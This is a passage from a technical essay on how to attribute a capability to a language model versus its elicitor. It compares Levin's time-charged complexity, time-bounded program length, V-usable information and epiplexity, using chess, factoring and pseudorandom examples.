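The elicitor's translation is everything that turns a question into the model's input and the model's output into an answer. The test is whether this translation is much easier than the task.

A fixed request to reason step by step passes, because adding the same few words to every question takes almost no computation. A script that works out each sum and gives the model the answer fails. An elicitor who asks the model for 20 possible chess moves and lets a chess engine choose one also fails. Replacing the model's suggestions with 20 random legal moves would show that the skill comes from the engine, because the engine would still play well.

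The test and a count of bits can give different results. The fixed transformer that runs any program in its prompt passes the test because it carries out the steps for each new question, even though the elicitor supplies the method. A tester who wants to know where the method came from still has to count the bits.

The tester also has to measure the work needed to produce the hint from the question alone, because someone who made N by multiplying two primes can put one of them in the prompt without factoring. Finzi and colleagues describe a similar difference between a crime novelist, who can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, and a reader, who has to work out the murderer from the clues.

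Simple tasks, such as adding two small numbers, are difficult to test this way because preparing the prompt can take as much computation as the task itself. With hard tasks, the tester usually has to compare the translation with the best known method, since mathematicians have rarely proved that no faster method exists. A single research problem is even harder to test, because the elicitor can type in seconds a hint that may have taken years to find.

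### Charging for time

One way to include work is to add a charge for running time to the length of a program. For a text x, the computer scientist Leonid Levin's measure is

Kt(x) = min [length of p + log₂ t],

where p is a program that prints x in t steps. Each doubling of the running time costs 1 bit. This matches the value of a hint, because one more unknown bit in a program also doubles the time needed to find it by blind search.

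In the factoring example, trying every divisor could take about 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, so the hint counts as about 1,024 bits, as many as it takes to write out p. Pollard's rho needs a program nearly as short but takes only about 2⁵¹² steps, which halves the count to about 512 bits. The value of the hint therefore depends on the best known factoring method.

Levin's measure does not fix the chess example. The logarithm of 10⁶⁰ is only 199 bits, so its value for the perfect-play program rises from 10,000 bits to just 10,199, even though the program could never finish.

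A strict time limit works better. Let C_T be the length of the shortest program that reaches the chosen score within T steps per question. The argument for C − b still holds with C_T in place of C if the adapted model also finishes in time. A tester could set T to the model's running time. A model with 7 billion weights does about 14 billion operations per token, or 1.4 × 10¹³ for an answer of 1,000 tokens. This limit rules out both the 10⁶⁰-step search and rerunning AlphaZero's training for every move.

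Even so, C_T may be small for strong play. Hobbyists have written strong chess programs that fit in 4 kilobytes, or about 33,000 bits. If one of these plays as well as the model within the limit, the model's credit for chess can't exceed about 33,000 bits.

The time limit makes C_T computable in principle, because a tester could run every program for T steps and see which ones reach the score. But there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs of 1,000 bits, so in practice the tester can still only find upper limits on C_T.

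Limiting a program's running time also does not account for how hard the program is to find. Suppose a fast generator turns a secret 256-bit seed into the answers to a million yes-or-no questions. A short, fast program containing the seed can reproduce all the answers, so C_T is small. A model that had memorised them without knowing the seed would therefore get very little credit. Finzi and colleagues make the same objection to Levin's measure and to other time-limited versions of Kolmogorov complexity.

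### Information that a limited predictor can use

Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put the limit on the predictor instead. In their example, encrypted messages have high mutual information with an opponent's plans but are of little use to someone who can't decrypt them.

Let V be a set of allowed predictors, such as all those that answer within a second. H_V(Y | X) is the shortest average code length for Y that any of them can achieve when it sees X, and H_V(Y) is the same without X. The usable information is

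I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information.

Suppose X is a 2,048-bit product of two random primes and Y is the smaller prime. By Shannon's measure, X contains all of the roughly 1,000 bits of information in Y. If no allowed predictor can factor such numbers, almost none of this information is usable. Adding Y to the prompt makes all of it usable, so the hint is worth about 1,000 bits.

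In Shannon's sense, decrypting a message with its key adds no information beyond what the message and the key already contained. According to *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), however, decrypting a text increases its usable information. The elicitor's computation therefore counts as part of what the elicitor supplied.

The value depends on which predictors the tester allows. If V contains every fast program, then for any particular number it contains one with that number's factors built in, so the measure needs a family of questions and is difficult to apply to a single problem like Navier–Stokes. Finzi and colleagues object that V limits the time a predictor takes to answer but not the time or data needed to find that predictor. The best predictor in V may therefore contain far more knowledge than the model being tested.

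Researchers have used the measure for other purposes. *Data Checklist* (2024) uses it to test datasets, and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses it to compare internal representations. Neither use shows whether a model had an ability before someone elicited it.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues limit the time for both finding a predictor and using it, and separate the patterns in data from the randomness. For data X and a time limit T, they look for the program P that minimises

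length of P + average of −log₂ P(X).

The length of the best program is the epiplexity, which measures the structure that an observer with this much computing power can extract. The remaining average code length is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to this observer.

The output of a good random-number generator has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because an observer without the seed can't find a pattern in it. Chess games have both, because an observer who can't search every line of play can still learn openings and tactics. Epiplexity therefore gives a sensible account of what AlphaZero gained from computing.

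Finzi and colleagues trained language models on records of chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and one with the position first. The two formats contain the same Shannon information, but with enough compute, the position-first format had higher epiplexity. After further training, models trained on it did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and much better at judging which side was ahead. An elicitor can therefore help a model learn more by reordering the data, without adding any Shannon information.

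More computing can lower epiplexity. In an experiment with another simple rule for updating a row of cells, models with limited computing learned increasingly complicated patterns to predict the result. Above a certain amount of computing, simulating the rule step by step worked better, and epiplexity fell abruptly. A capability score based on epiplexity could therefore fall when the tester allows more computing, even if the model has not changed.

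The paper uses epiplexity to rate data, not to attribute a capability to a model. It also defines a version that treats an existing model as given, which could help identify the most useful additional data for that model. A tester might compare the epiplexity of worked solutions with and without the model given, much as C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ) compares program lengths. But epiplexity counts all the structure in the data, including structure irrelevant to the task.

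Time limits also make it harder to divide credit, because the order of the information matters. Two random primes followed by their product are easier to predict than the product followed by the primes, since multiplying is easier than factoring. The total information is the same in either order for an observer with unlimited time, but it can differ for one with a time limit, so the shares of credit for the model and the elicitor may not add up to the whole.
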